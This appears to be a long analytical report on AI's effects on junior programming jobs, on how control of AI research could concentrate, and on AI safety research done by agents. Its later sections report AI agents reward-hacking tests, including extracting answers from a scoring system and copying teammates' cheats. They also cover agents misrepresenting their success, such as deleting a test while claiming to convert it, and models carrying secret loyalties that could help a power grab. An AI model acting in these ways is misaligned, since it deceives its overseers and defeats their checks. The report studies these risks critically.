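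### Why other studies find almost nothing

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard also studied Denmark, and got a very different result. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and matched the answers to official records. In 2025 they ruled out average effects of more than 1% on pay or hours. In later work they found the same gap between young and older workers as in the US, but the gap was no larger at firms that encourage staff to use AI.

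That counts strongly against the simplest explanation, in which a company buys an AI tool and then stops hiring juniors. But staff may use AI whether or not their employer encourages it, and a manager who expects better agents next year may stop hiring before using any. Bonin and colleagues instead asked whether a firm used AI at all, and found an effect only at small firms, which a survey of larger workplaces could easily miss.

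The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the US government's monthly household survey. This is largely consistent with the payroll results, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of Stanford's sample, and the two most exposed groups of occupations make up 66%. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19% shortfall among young workers in the exposed occupations comes to 0.9% of total employment, which is easy to miss in national figures.

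A change in employment among young programmers would also be hard to detect in the household survey. In a survey of 50,000 employed people, about 690 would be software developers, and about 50 of those would be aged 22 to 25 if developers had the same mix of ages as everyone else. If ten of them lost their jobs, it would be hard to distinguish the drop from sampling noise. Payroll data can reveal much smaller changes, but they cover only employers that use ADP.

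Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

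This is good evidence against a general collapse in work for graduates. It is weaker evidence about programming, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The wider job market wasn't strong either. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, although unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

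*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds an effect on pay but none on employment, the reverse of the usual pattern. It estimates that real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most. The fall was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, with no significant effect on top earners. I find it hard to believe that AI caused this, since programmers use AI far more than most service workers do. Low-paid Americans got unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage probably explains some of the slowdown.

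### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap and people were spending more time online. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to above 5%, which made investors less willing to wait for profits, and companies cut back. Over-hiring alone could easily explain a fall as small as the one in computer systems design.

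Pandemic over-hiring and higher interest rates don't explain the young workers' gap so well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and the later decline took them below it. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and all computer occupations, where over-hiring was worst.

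The timing of the slump also supports the sceptics. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found a drop in hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and UK starting in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, and it could not have replaced many programmers. With the fullest set of controls, the declines in the ADP data become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes. AI explains what happened in 2025 and 2026 much better than it explains the start of the slump.

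US tax law made matters worse for software companies. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years instead of taking it all in the year they paid. A company that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on programmers would make no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it would owe 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. A small company might employ one or two fewer programmers as a result.

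In 2025, Congress restored the full deduction for work done in the US, yet the employment gap between young and old workers kept growing. The tax rule should also have affected senior programmers at least as much as juniors, and it should have had little effect on customer service staff, whose employment follows the same age pattern. The rule may well have contributed to the slump in software jobs between 2022 and 2025, but it seems a poor explanation for the decline in junior employment.

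Offshoring and remote work are harder to dismiss as explanations. Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that junior hiring has fallen in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work can explain the fall. Fairlie and Wu also find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. If someone can do a job from home in Ohio, someone in Bangalore can often do it too, and new staff learn less when nobody sits near them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, but many of the same jobs suit both AI and remote work, so the data can't separate the two effects very well.

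I suspect AI has caused a substantial part of the decline in junior hiring since 2024, and much less of the earlier decline. The best reason to think so is that the decline is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI, which we wouldn't expect if interest rates or taxes were the cause.

### Researchers

There is much less evidence on researchers. Many doctoral students are funded by fellowships and don't appear in payroll records, and official job categories group research assistants with many other kinds of staff.

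AI companies still competed hard for people as their agents improved. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI's workforce has also grown quickly, and Anthropic kept hiring in 2026. The theory of weak links would predict this, because when agents can run experiments cheaply, someone who can choose the right experiment is worth more. But we can infer little about the pay of ordinary researchers from these few hundred people.

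The US government expects demand for research to keep growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecast 8.6% more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services by 2035, partly because of demand for AI research and consulting, compared with 3.5% more across the economy. Such projections usually assume fairly gradual change, so they would be badly wrong if AI agents learned to do most research within the decade.

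AI has already changed what mathematicians do, but not yet how many of them have jobs. Some, like Khanna, Putterman and Song, now check and explain a model's ideas. Established professors can do this because they spent years finding proofs themselves.

Doctoral students are in a more awkward position. A supervisor usually starts a student on a problem hard enough to teach something and easy enough to finish. These problems are often precise and not very famous, which makes them well suited to cheap AI labour. A student can still learn from solving a problem that a model could solve in an afternoon, but can't easily build a career on publishing the answer.

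It will be hard to tell from student numbers whether AI is discouraging universities from training researchers. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation offered about 1,500 graduate fellowships, down from just over 2,000 the year before, and many universities admitted fewer doctoral students because they feared cuts to federal funding. Student numbers would probably have fallen in 2025 and 2026 even without AI.

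### Programmers as supervisors

Programmers who still have jobs spend more of their time telling agents what to do and checking the results. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. For the rest, they had to supervise Claude or work alongside it.

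Agents have since taken on much longer tasks. A June 2026 OpenAI study of its coding agent, Codex, estimated that by May, about 81% of individual users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour, and about 26% had given it one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated how long each task would take, and the figures count anyone who made even one such request, so they don't show how many users routinely hand over a full day's work.

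Through August 2025, the average OpenAI employee produced less than 10% of their AI output with Codex rather than ChatGPT. By June 2026, the figure was over 85%, even for lawyers and recruiters. Median use in the research department was 56 times higher than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. Other companies will probably change more slowly, because OpenAI's staff have unlimited access to their own product and are strongly encouraged to use it.

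The study's most important finding for programmers may be that non-programmers are starting to write code. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. A finance analyst who once asked a junior programmer for a small data tool can now have an agent build it. No programmer loses a job when this happens, and statistics on programmers' employment don't count the analyst's tool as programming. But the small, low-risk tasks that people used to give newcomers disappear.

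Interviewees at Anthropic worried about this in their own work. Some said they asked Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, which saved time but gave senior staff fewer chances to teach. Others feared losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. If these interviewees are right, fewer people will be able to spot agents' mistakes as the agents improve.

### Where future experts would learn

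Junior staff have always learned by doing simple work that someone had to do anyway, and the value of that work covered much of the cost of training them. Once AI agents do that work for less, employers have to cover much more of the training cost themselves.

For example, suppose a junior programmer costs $100,000 a year, including the time seniors spend helping, and does work worth $70,000. The company loses $60,000 over the first two years. If the programmer then produces $30,000 a year more than they cost, the company gets its money back after two more years. But if agents can do the junior's work for $20,000 a year, that work is worth only $20,000, and the company loses $160,000 over the first two years. The programmer would then have to stay more than five more years for the company to get its money back, and many would leave sooner for a rival that had paid nothing to train them.

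Every company would therefore rather hire seniors someone else has trained. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, has asked employers to invest in beginners and warns that otherwise "they're not going to have mid-level career people in a few years". Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now want graduates who can step into something like middle management. In principle, juniors could accept lower pay until they had learned enough, but so far companies have cut hiring instead of starting pay.

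A shortage of senior engineers isn't inevitable. The number of recent US graduates in computing tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, so companies could hire fewer beginners than before and still train a lot of people. But students are already responding, and by spring 2026 enrolment in computer and information science at four-year colleges had fallen by 8.4%. If agents improve quickly enough, companies may also need fewer senior engineers by the time a shortage arrives. That would solve the employers' problem, but someone would still need to notice if the agents made a serious mistake.

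People may learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and they weren't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who just had it write the code.

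The experiment was small and tested people soon after a single short session, so it can't show that years of using agents would make someone a worse engineer. It does suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. A junior programmer could learn more from an assistant that explains every line than from a busy colleague. But a junior with a deadline has a strong reason to ask for the finished code instead, and Anthropic's engineers, who were already experts, were tempted to do the same.

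### Labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers across the economy, we would expect workers' share of income to fall. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (*International Business Times*, December 2026) reports that US employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share had been slightly above half in recent years and about 58% around 1970.

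AI can't be the whole reason, because the trend is much older than today's agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a long-running rise in capital's share of income. It also finds no break in productivity growth, which should have jumped if companies were producing the same goods with far fewer people.

The young workers' gap is also too small to explain much of it. Even if all those missing jobs had vanished and nobody had found other work, total pay would be at most about 0.9% lower, and pay's share of income would fall by less than half a percentage point. The true effect would be much smaller, since young people earn less than average and most of those affected probably found something else to do.

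AI can also lower pay's share of gross domestic income without replacing anyone. That income includes company profits and an allowance for equipment wearing out, and both rise when companies build data centres full of expensive chips that last only a few years. If pay is 50 out of a total income of 100, and data centres raise the total to 101, pay's share falls from 50% to 49.5% even though every worker earns as much as before.

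## Who controls progress when research needs few people?

Companies have to compete for human researchers, who can object to a project or leave for a rival. If most research moved to AI agents, a company would mainly need chips, electricity and a few people to direct the work. A small number of people could then end up choosing which technologies the world develops and who gets to use them first.

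The argument that control of progress will become concentrated has four steps. First, research output comes to depend more on compute than on staff. Second, a few companies own very large amounts of compute. Third, the company with the best model can use it before anyone else to build the next one. Fourth, that company's lead grows as a result. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence for the first three steps, but very little for the fourth.

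### More chips instead of more staff

In the past, extra chips let a company's researchers run more experiments. Now the company can also use them to run agents that do some of the research. By October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost about twice as much as a junior researcher at API prices. People still choose the projects, but the company can expand its research without hiring many more researchers.

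Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. No company could run nearly that many today, and progress would not speed up in proportion if one could. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, a company needs nearly four times the compute to double its pace. Smaller companies therefore trail by less in research speed than in compute.

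### Who owns the chips

China has plenty of electricity but far fewer AI chips than the United States. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. The site's working chips could do about as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, had about 14 times that capacity.

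The estimate for the Chinese site could be off by a factor of two, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed this one, but that would barely narrow the gap with Colossus 2.

The United States also has a large lead in comparisons of whole countries. Parrack puts its advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, while the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026) project in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's chips will provide about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia's. The overall gap between the countries is smaller partly because Chinese companies also use imported chips.

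The size of the gap therefore depends on US export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in one year would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chip owners also have to keep buying to maintain their share. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a company that bought nothing for a year would see its share fall by 70%, and a ninefold lead equals about 22 months of growth.

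Companies can also do research on chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the site's chips, but Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the AI company Reflection also use them. Renting lets more companies compete, although the owner can raise the price or take the chips back when a contract ends.

### Who uses the best model first

AI companies have often used new models internally for months before releasing them. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but didn't release it until June. Some of the delay is for safety testing, but a company can use the model to help develop its successor during that time.

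Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more models to themselves as agents get better at AI research. A public model also helps rivals, and a company might gain more from faster research than from selling access. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, which suggests it will not release anything it builds before then.

Most companies have good reasons to release their models. Around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, researchers told the publication Transformer that the best internal models were probably only one release ahead of the public ones, because companies need to impress investors. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said of supposedly hidden models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." A company that withheld its best model could also lose customers to a rival that didn't, leaving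 it less money for chips. Withholding is safest for a company so far ahead that customers would stay with its older models.

Outsiders may not find out if a company does this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model, so governments have little information about models that companies use only internally. Stix and colleagues add that if progress came entirely from better software, there would be no new data centres to reveal it. Outsiders knew more by late 2026, because OpenAI had published figures on its agents and METR had examined Anthropic's data, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to make public.

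### Does a lead grow?

Suppose two companies have the same amount of compute, and one is three months ahead. The leader's better model speeds up its research, but three months later the other company has an equally good model and gets the same speedup. The second company stays three months behind, however fast both go, but the difference between their models at any given moment grows as progress speeds up. If progress became nine times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 27 months of progress at the old pace.

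Davidson and colleagues worry about this case. They cite a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. If that happened, a company four months ahead could have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2.

The delay itself can grow only if the leader has some advantage that the follower doesn't get three months later, such as more chips. Parrack estimates that the leader does in 6.3 months what takes the follower a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would grow to nearly nine months within a year.

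So far, the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, hasn't grown like that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's benchmark score and the day that open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
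| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the model was 93 days behind, 29 more than at its release, because no open-weight model had beaten it since. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, and that only Opus 5.5 scored higher on one independent index.

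The true gap is probably wider than three months. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If they typically use a new model for three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about six months behind. Wang puts the US lead over Chinese companies at six to nine months. Kimi also did less well on real work than on benchmarks. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that it came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave agents real tasks.

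A constant delay in releasing models could explain a gap of six months, but not a gap that keeps growing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in compute. The prediction about models was too optimistic, but a company with far fewer chips has stayed close to the leaders.

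Followers can do this partly because copying takes fewer resources than discovering. They know from the leader's results that something is possible, and often have a good idea of how to do it. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Parrack warns that either distillation or the theft of model weights or research secrets could wipe out much of the US lead overnight.

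Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold each year, while the compute needed to match any given model falls to a third of the previous year's amount. If today's best model costs $1 billion to develop, a frontier model in two years would cost $6.25 billion, while matching today's model would cost only about $110 million if the price of compute stayed the same. Fewer companies could then afford to develop the best model, though many more could afford to stay within two years of it. That delay might matter little to a company that wants a good coding agent, but a great deal to a country that needs to defend itself against the newest models.

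The rising cost of developing frontier AI models hasn't yet reduced the number of competitors. Davidson and colleagues counted only four groups developing the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that. They still expect the number to fall because of rising costs, faster progress at the leading companies and possible government takeovers.

The leaders also lose time in ways that followers may not. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its agents took about 20% as much inference compute as running them. Mink thinks a compounding lead is plausible because researchers who use a model early also learn how to work with it, but OpenAI's figures don't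 show how large such a lead would be.

Ideas also spread when staff change jobs. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic brings knowledge of what worked and, often more usefully, what didn't. These moves mostly spread knowledge among rich companies. Wang notes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they can use much more compute there. If agents did most of the research, the knowledge would be in their logs and code, and rivals would have fewer people to hire.

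### What small teams can do

Cheap AI labour also lets small teams do work that used to require large ones. Many university groups could afford the $18,000 that Anthropic's agents spent on their AI safety research, and three computer scientists solved the minimum spanning tree problem using a model. In mathematics and ordinary software, a small team with a good question can now compete with a large department.

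Cheap AI labour tends to spread influence in fields where thinking is the main expense, and to concentrate it in fields that need expensive equipment. AI research is in the second group because its experiments need so many chips. A university group can run thousands of small experiments, but it can't check whether a method works in a frontier training run. AI research also produces the agents that everyone else uses.

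Open weights give small teams some protection, because the developer can't take back a downloaded model or raise its price. But few teams can run the best open models on their own computers. Even compressed, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it in memory would require at least 18 H100s. Most people will use it through a company that has the chips.

### When nobody can refuse

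Concentration of control within a company may matter as much as concentration between companies. Many employees now work with their company's newest models because their research requires it. Davidson and colleagues point out that if agents replaced those employees, only a few executives might still have access to the models. The executives could also give more compute to their own projects.

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, resign or tell the public. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office within ten months.

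Technology workers have used the same power. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, though other companies took over the work. Staff can also use this power to protect an executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

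A project that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal project has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is over 99%. With ten people, it is less than 10%, and probably lower still if the leader chose them for loyalty.

Agents could replace the other 490 people without adding to the risk of exposure. Stix and colleagues note that a company could train its AI systems not to strike. Davidson and colleagues describe "singularly loyal" systems, which openly follow one leader's orders, and systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve everyone while working for one person. An executive whose agents built the next generation of models could have them pass on such a loyalty without anyone else knowing. If the military later used those models to control weapons, the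 executive might be able to seize power without persuading any soldiers to help.

This last scenario requires AI far more capable than today's, and a government willing to give it control of much of the military. Davidson and colleagues also think it would currently be very hard to insert secret loyalties into a well-known model without anyone noticing. They expect strong pressure to make AI systems obey the law, especially in government and the military.

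An agent that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than people are. Nobody could bribe or frighten it, and if one copy refused an order, the others probably would too. But this similarity between copies also makes the safeguard fragile, because whoever controls the training can change them all at once, while a leader who wants to corrupt 500 people has to win them over one by one. Agents are also easier to deceive than people, because they often know only what someone tells them. And an agent that only obeys the law would still carry out legal orders that many employees would refuse on moral grounds.

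### If states and firms don't need workers

Governments also depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares cheap AI labour to oil. A government that gets most of its income from oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't need their taxes to pay officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine fear that AI could put every government, and many companies, in that position.

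Suppose educating a student costs a government $10,000 and raises the taxes the student pays over a career by $15,000. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the student will pay for the education. If AI reduces the student's future wages so that the extra taxes come to only $3,000, the government will pay only if it has some other reason to.

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over society without a coup, a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Each decision to replace a person with AI might be sensible, but together these decisions could leave people with little say in how the economy and government work. Stix and colleagues describe a similar path, in which a government comes to rely on one company's AI for critical operations and the company gains political power that nobody voted to give it.

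A company might even legally outgrow the state, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues mention but don't analyse. If it started with 1% of a country's output and grew 50% a year while everything else grew 3%, it would produce more than the rest of the country after about 12 years. It would have to keep up that pace despite shortages of chips, energy and customers, and the government would have those 12 years to tax it or break it up.

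Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil. It became very rich from oil and is still a democracy with generous public services, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but do vote. These are good reasons to doubt that governments will abandon people as soon as they stop needing their labour. But elections have force only because officials, judges and soldiers accept the results. AI might take over those jobs, which Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to do.

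*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a real weakness, because in a gradual process people will lose jobs and income while they can still vote, strike and protest, and they may well force governments to change course. The objection is weaker if the changes are hard to notice, or if each country fears falling behind the others.

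How long people keep that power depends on how much essential work still needs them. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, as Jones and Tonetti assume in one case, almost all income eventually goes to workers, and a strike by the people who do those tasks could stop the whole economy. People might therefore have more bargaining power when AI does most of the work than they have now. They could lose it very quickly if machines then learned to do the remaining tasks.

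## Does cheap research labour make AI development safer or more dangerous?

Even if nobody uses AI agents to seize power, the agents may not do what their developers want. Safety researchers look for ways to train models to behave well and to detect when they don't. Much of this work is thinking, coding and running small experiments, so a company that can run many copies of an AI researcher to make AI more capable can also run them to make it safer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas for safety research than people to pursue them. Agents could take over the well-defined problems, leaving people free to work on the vaguer ones.

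The same labour also speeds up the development of more capable models, which gives safety researchers more to do. And large numbers of agents are hard to supervise, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

### Agents as safety researchers

Wen and colleagues ran the Anthropic experiment in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap. The experiment imitates a problem people may face later, that of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a model eight times as large for the more capable AI. The small model predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the agents had to find a way to train the large model well using only those predictions, which were often wrong.

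The score for each method was the share of the gap it closed:

score = (accuracy with the method − small model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − small model's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the large model reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, the score of 0.23 that two researchers reached in seven days would mean an accuracy of 64.6%. The agents' score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

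Nine agents worked in parallel for five days, and some succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail. One method closed 75% of the gap. It checked how well each of the small model's judgements fitted the large model's internal representation of the replies, then trained on the better-fitting half.

The agents worked for 800 hours at about $22 an hour, or about $17,600 in total. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The agents cost about as much as the people and got a far better result. But the agents had seven times as many hours, and the researchers only adjusted four existing methods, so people with more time would probably have narrowed the gap. Agents are also getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year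 since 2023.

The results carried over only partly to other problems. When Wen and colleagues applied the best method to new data, it scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was still double the human baseline, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that the way they asked the model for its preferences was too crude, so this one trial doesn't show that the method can't work on large models.

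The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics test, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so the agents could ignore the small model's judgements. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

A score like this one requires correct answers that people already know and can hide from the agents. Many safety questions have no such answers. For example, researchers can't look up whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in safety research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game. They hope a general solution to the problem they studied would help with other safety questions, because people could then train a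 strong model on imperfect human judgements and still get good answers from it.

Somebody would still have to understand the research. So far, Wen and colleagues have needed much less time to check the agents' ideas than they would have needed to think of them. They expect this to change if companies reward agents only for results, because the agents may then come up with methods that work but nobody can understand.

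### Safety's share of the gains

Cheap labour helps safety keep up only if agents are as useful in safety research as in other AI research and companies give safety enough compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic used almost 16 hours of chip time on other research and development for each hour on safety, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

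If agents double the output of both capability and safety research, each new model gets as much safety research as before, in half the time. But suppose agents can do three quarters of capability research and only half of safety research, because so many safety questions have no score to measure progress by. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would make capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, so each new model would get half as much safety research as before. To make up for that, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of compute from 6% to about 11%.

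Capability research is probably easier to automate. Companies can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score better, and METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes mostly from tasks of this kind. However, safety research may account for more of the effort than its 6% share of compute suggests, since a safety researcher who reads transcripts or designs a test needs few chips. The 6% figure also covers only one week at one company. Some research belongs in both categories. A good way to train strong models on weak supervision would make them both safer and more useful.

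Anthropic's daily spending on compute would pay for almost 6,000 repeats of Wen and colleagues' experiment. For experiments that small, the company would run out of well-designed problems long before it ran out of money for compute. But safety methods also have to work on the largest models, and testing them there requires the same scarce chips as the rest of AI research.

### More work than anyone can read

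According to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents run at once inside the company, and in August its agents made more than a billion decisions. At 30 seconds per decision, checking that month's decisions would take about 52,000 people working full time for a month.

Anthropic would need about 52 people to check a random sample of one in a thousand of its agents' decisions. This would be a good way to find repeated bad behaviour. If agents did the same wrong thing 5,000 times in a month, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of missing every case. But it would have a 99.9% chance of missing a single disastrous decision.

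An automated monitor can check every decision, but people still have to review its alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the billion decisions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless decision in 10,000. It would raise about 100,900 alarms, of which 900 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would again be full-time work for about 50 people, and more than 99% of the alarms would be false. Monitoring also uses chips that could do other work.

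Anthropic's staff already have more agent output to read than they can manage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that by August, agents working interactively with staff did six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to keep track of their agents instead.

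Reading only an agent's own summary would be much quicker, but the summary may be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted a test it couldn't convert. At that 2% rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would get about 200 misleading reports daily, and most would look just like the honest ones.

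### Copies share the same faults

Companies often ask several people to check important work because different people tend to miss different things. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of faults will get past all three. But if the reviewers are three copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10%.

Copies of a model probably miss some of the same faults and differ on others. Suppose the model can't recognise 5% of faults, and each copy misses another 5% or so at random. One copy misses about 10%. Three copies together miss just over 5%, and a thousand still miss 5%. Beyond the first few, extra copies catch almost no additional faults, however cheap they are.

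Wen and colleagues saw copies converge this way when the copies looked for ideas. When one team of nine agents was given no directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches. Each agent in the team that did best got its own starting direction, which The Decoder describes as deliberately vague. That kept the ideas varied and led to better scores in less time. Asking Claude for a long list of ideas in advance didn't help, because the list was lopsided too, and having copies debate the ideas only partly fixed this.

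These results are about ideas rather than mistakes, and giving a model a starting direction won't help it see a fault it can't recognise. A reviewer model from another company might see the fault, if its developers trained it differently. One advantage of shared faults is that once researchers find a fault in one copy, they know where to look in the others and can correct every copy with one round of training, which they can't do with a thousand human reviewers.

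The risk is greatest when agents do the safety research. If a model has a subtle bad tendency, copies of it may overlook that tendency when they test the next model, which may do the same when it tests its successor. People would have to find the problem themselves while reading less and less of the work.

### Bad habits spread between agents

Agents that work together can also learn bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as Wen and colleagues' agents did.

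Vaid asked agents to write programs that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty, so a correct program couldn't pass it. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. They cheated 4% of the time when they saw only honest work in the record, and 94% of the time when they saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result.

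Catching the cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents copy accepted cheats because acceptance looks like permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test it can't pass honestly.

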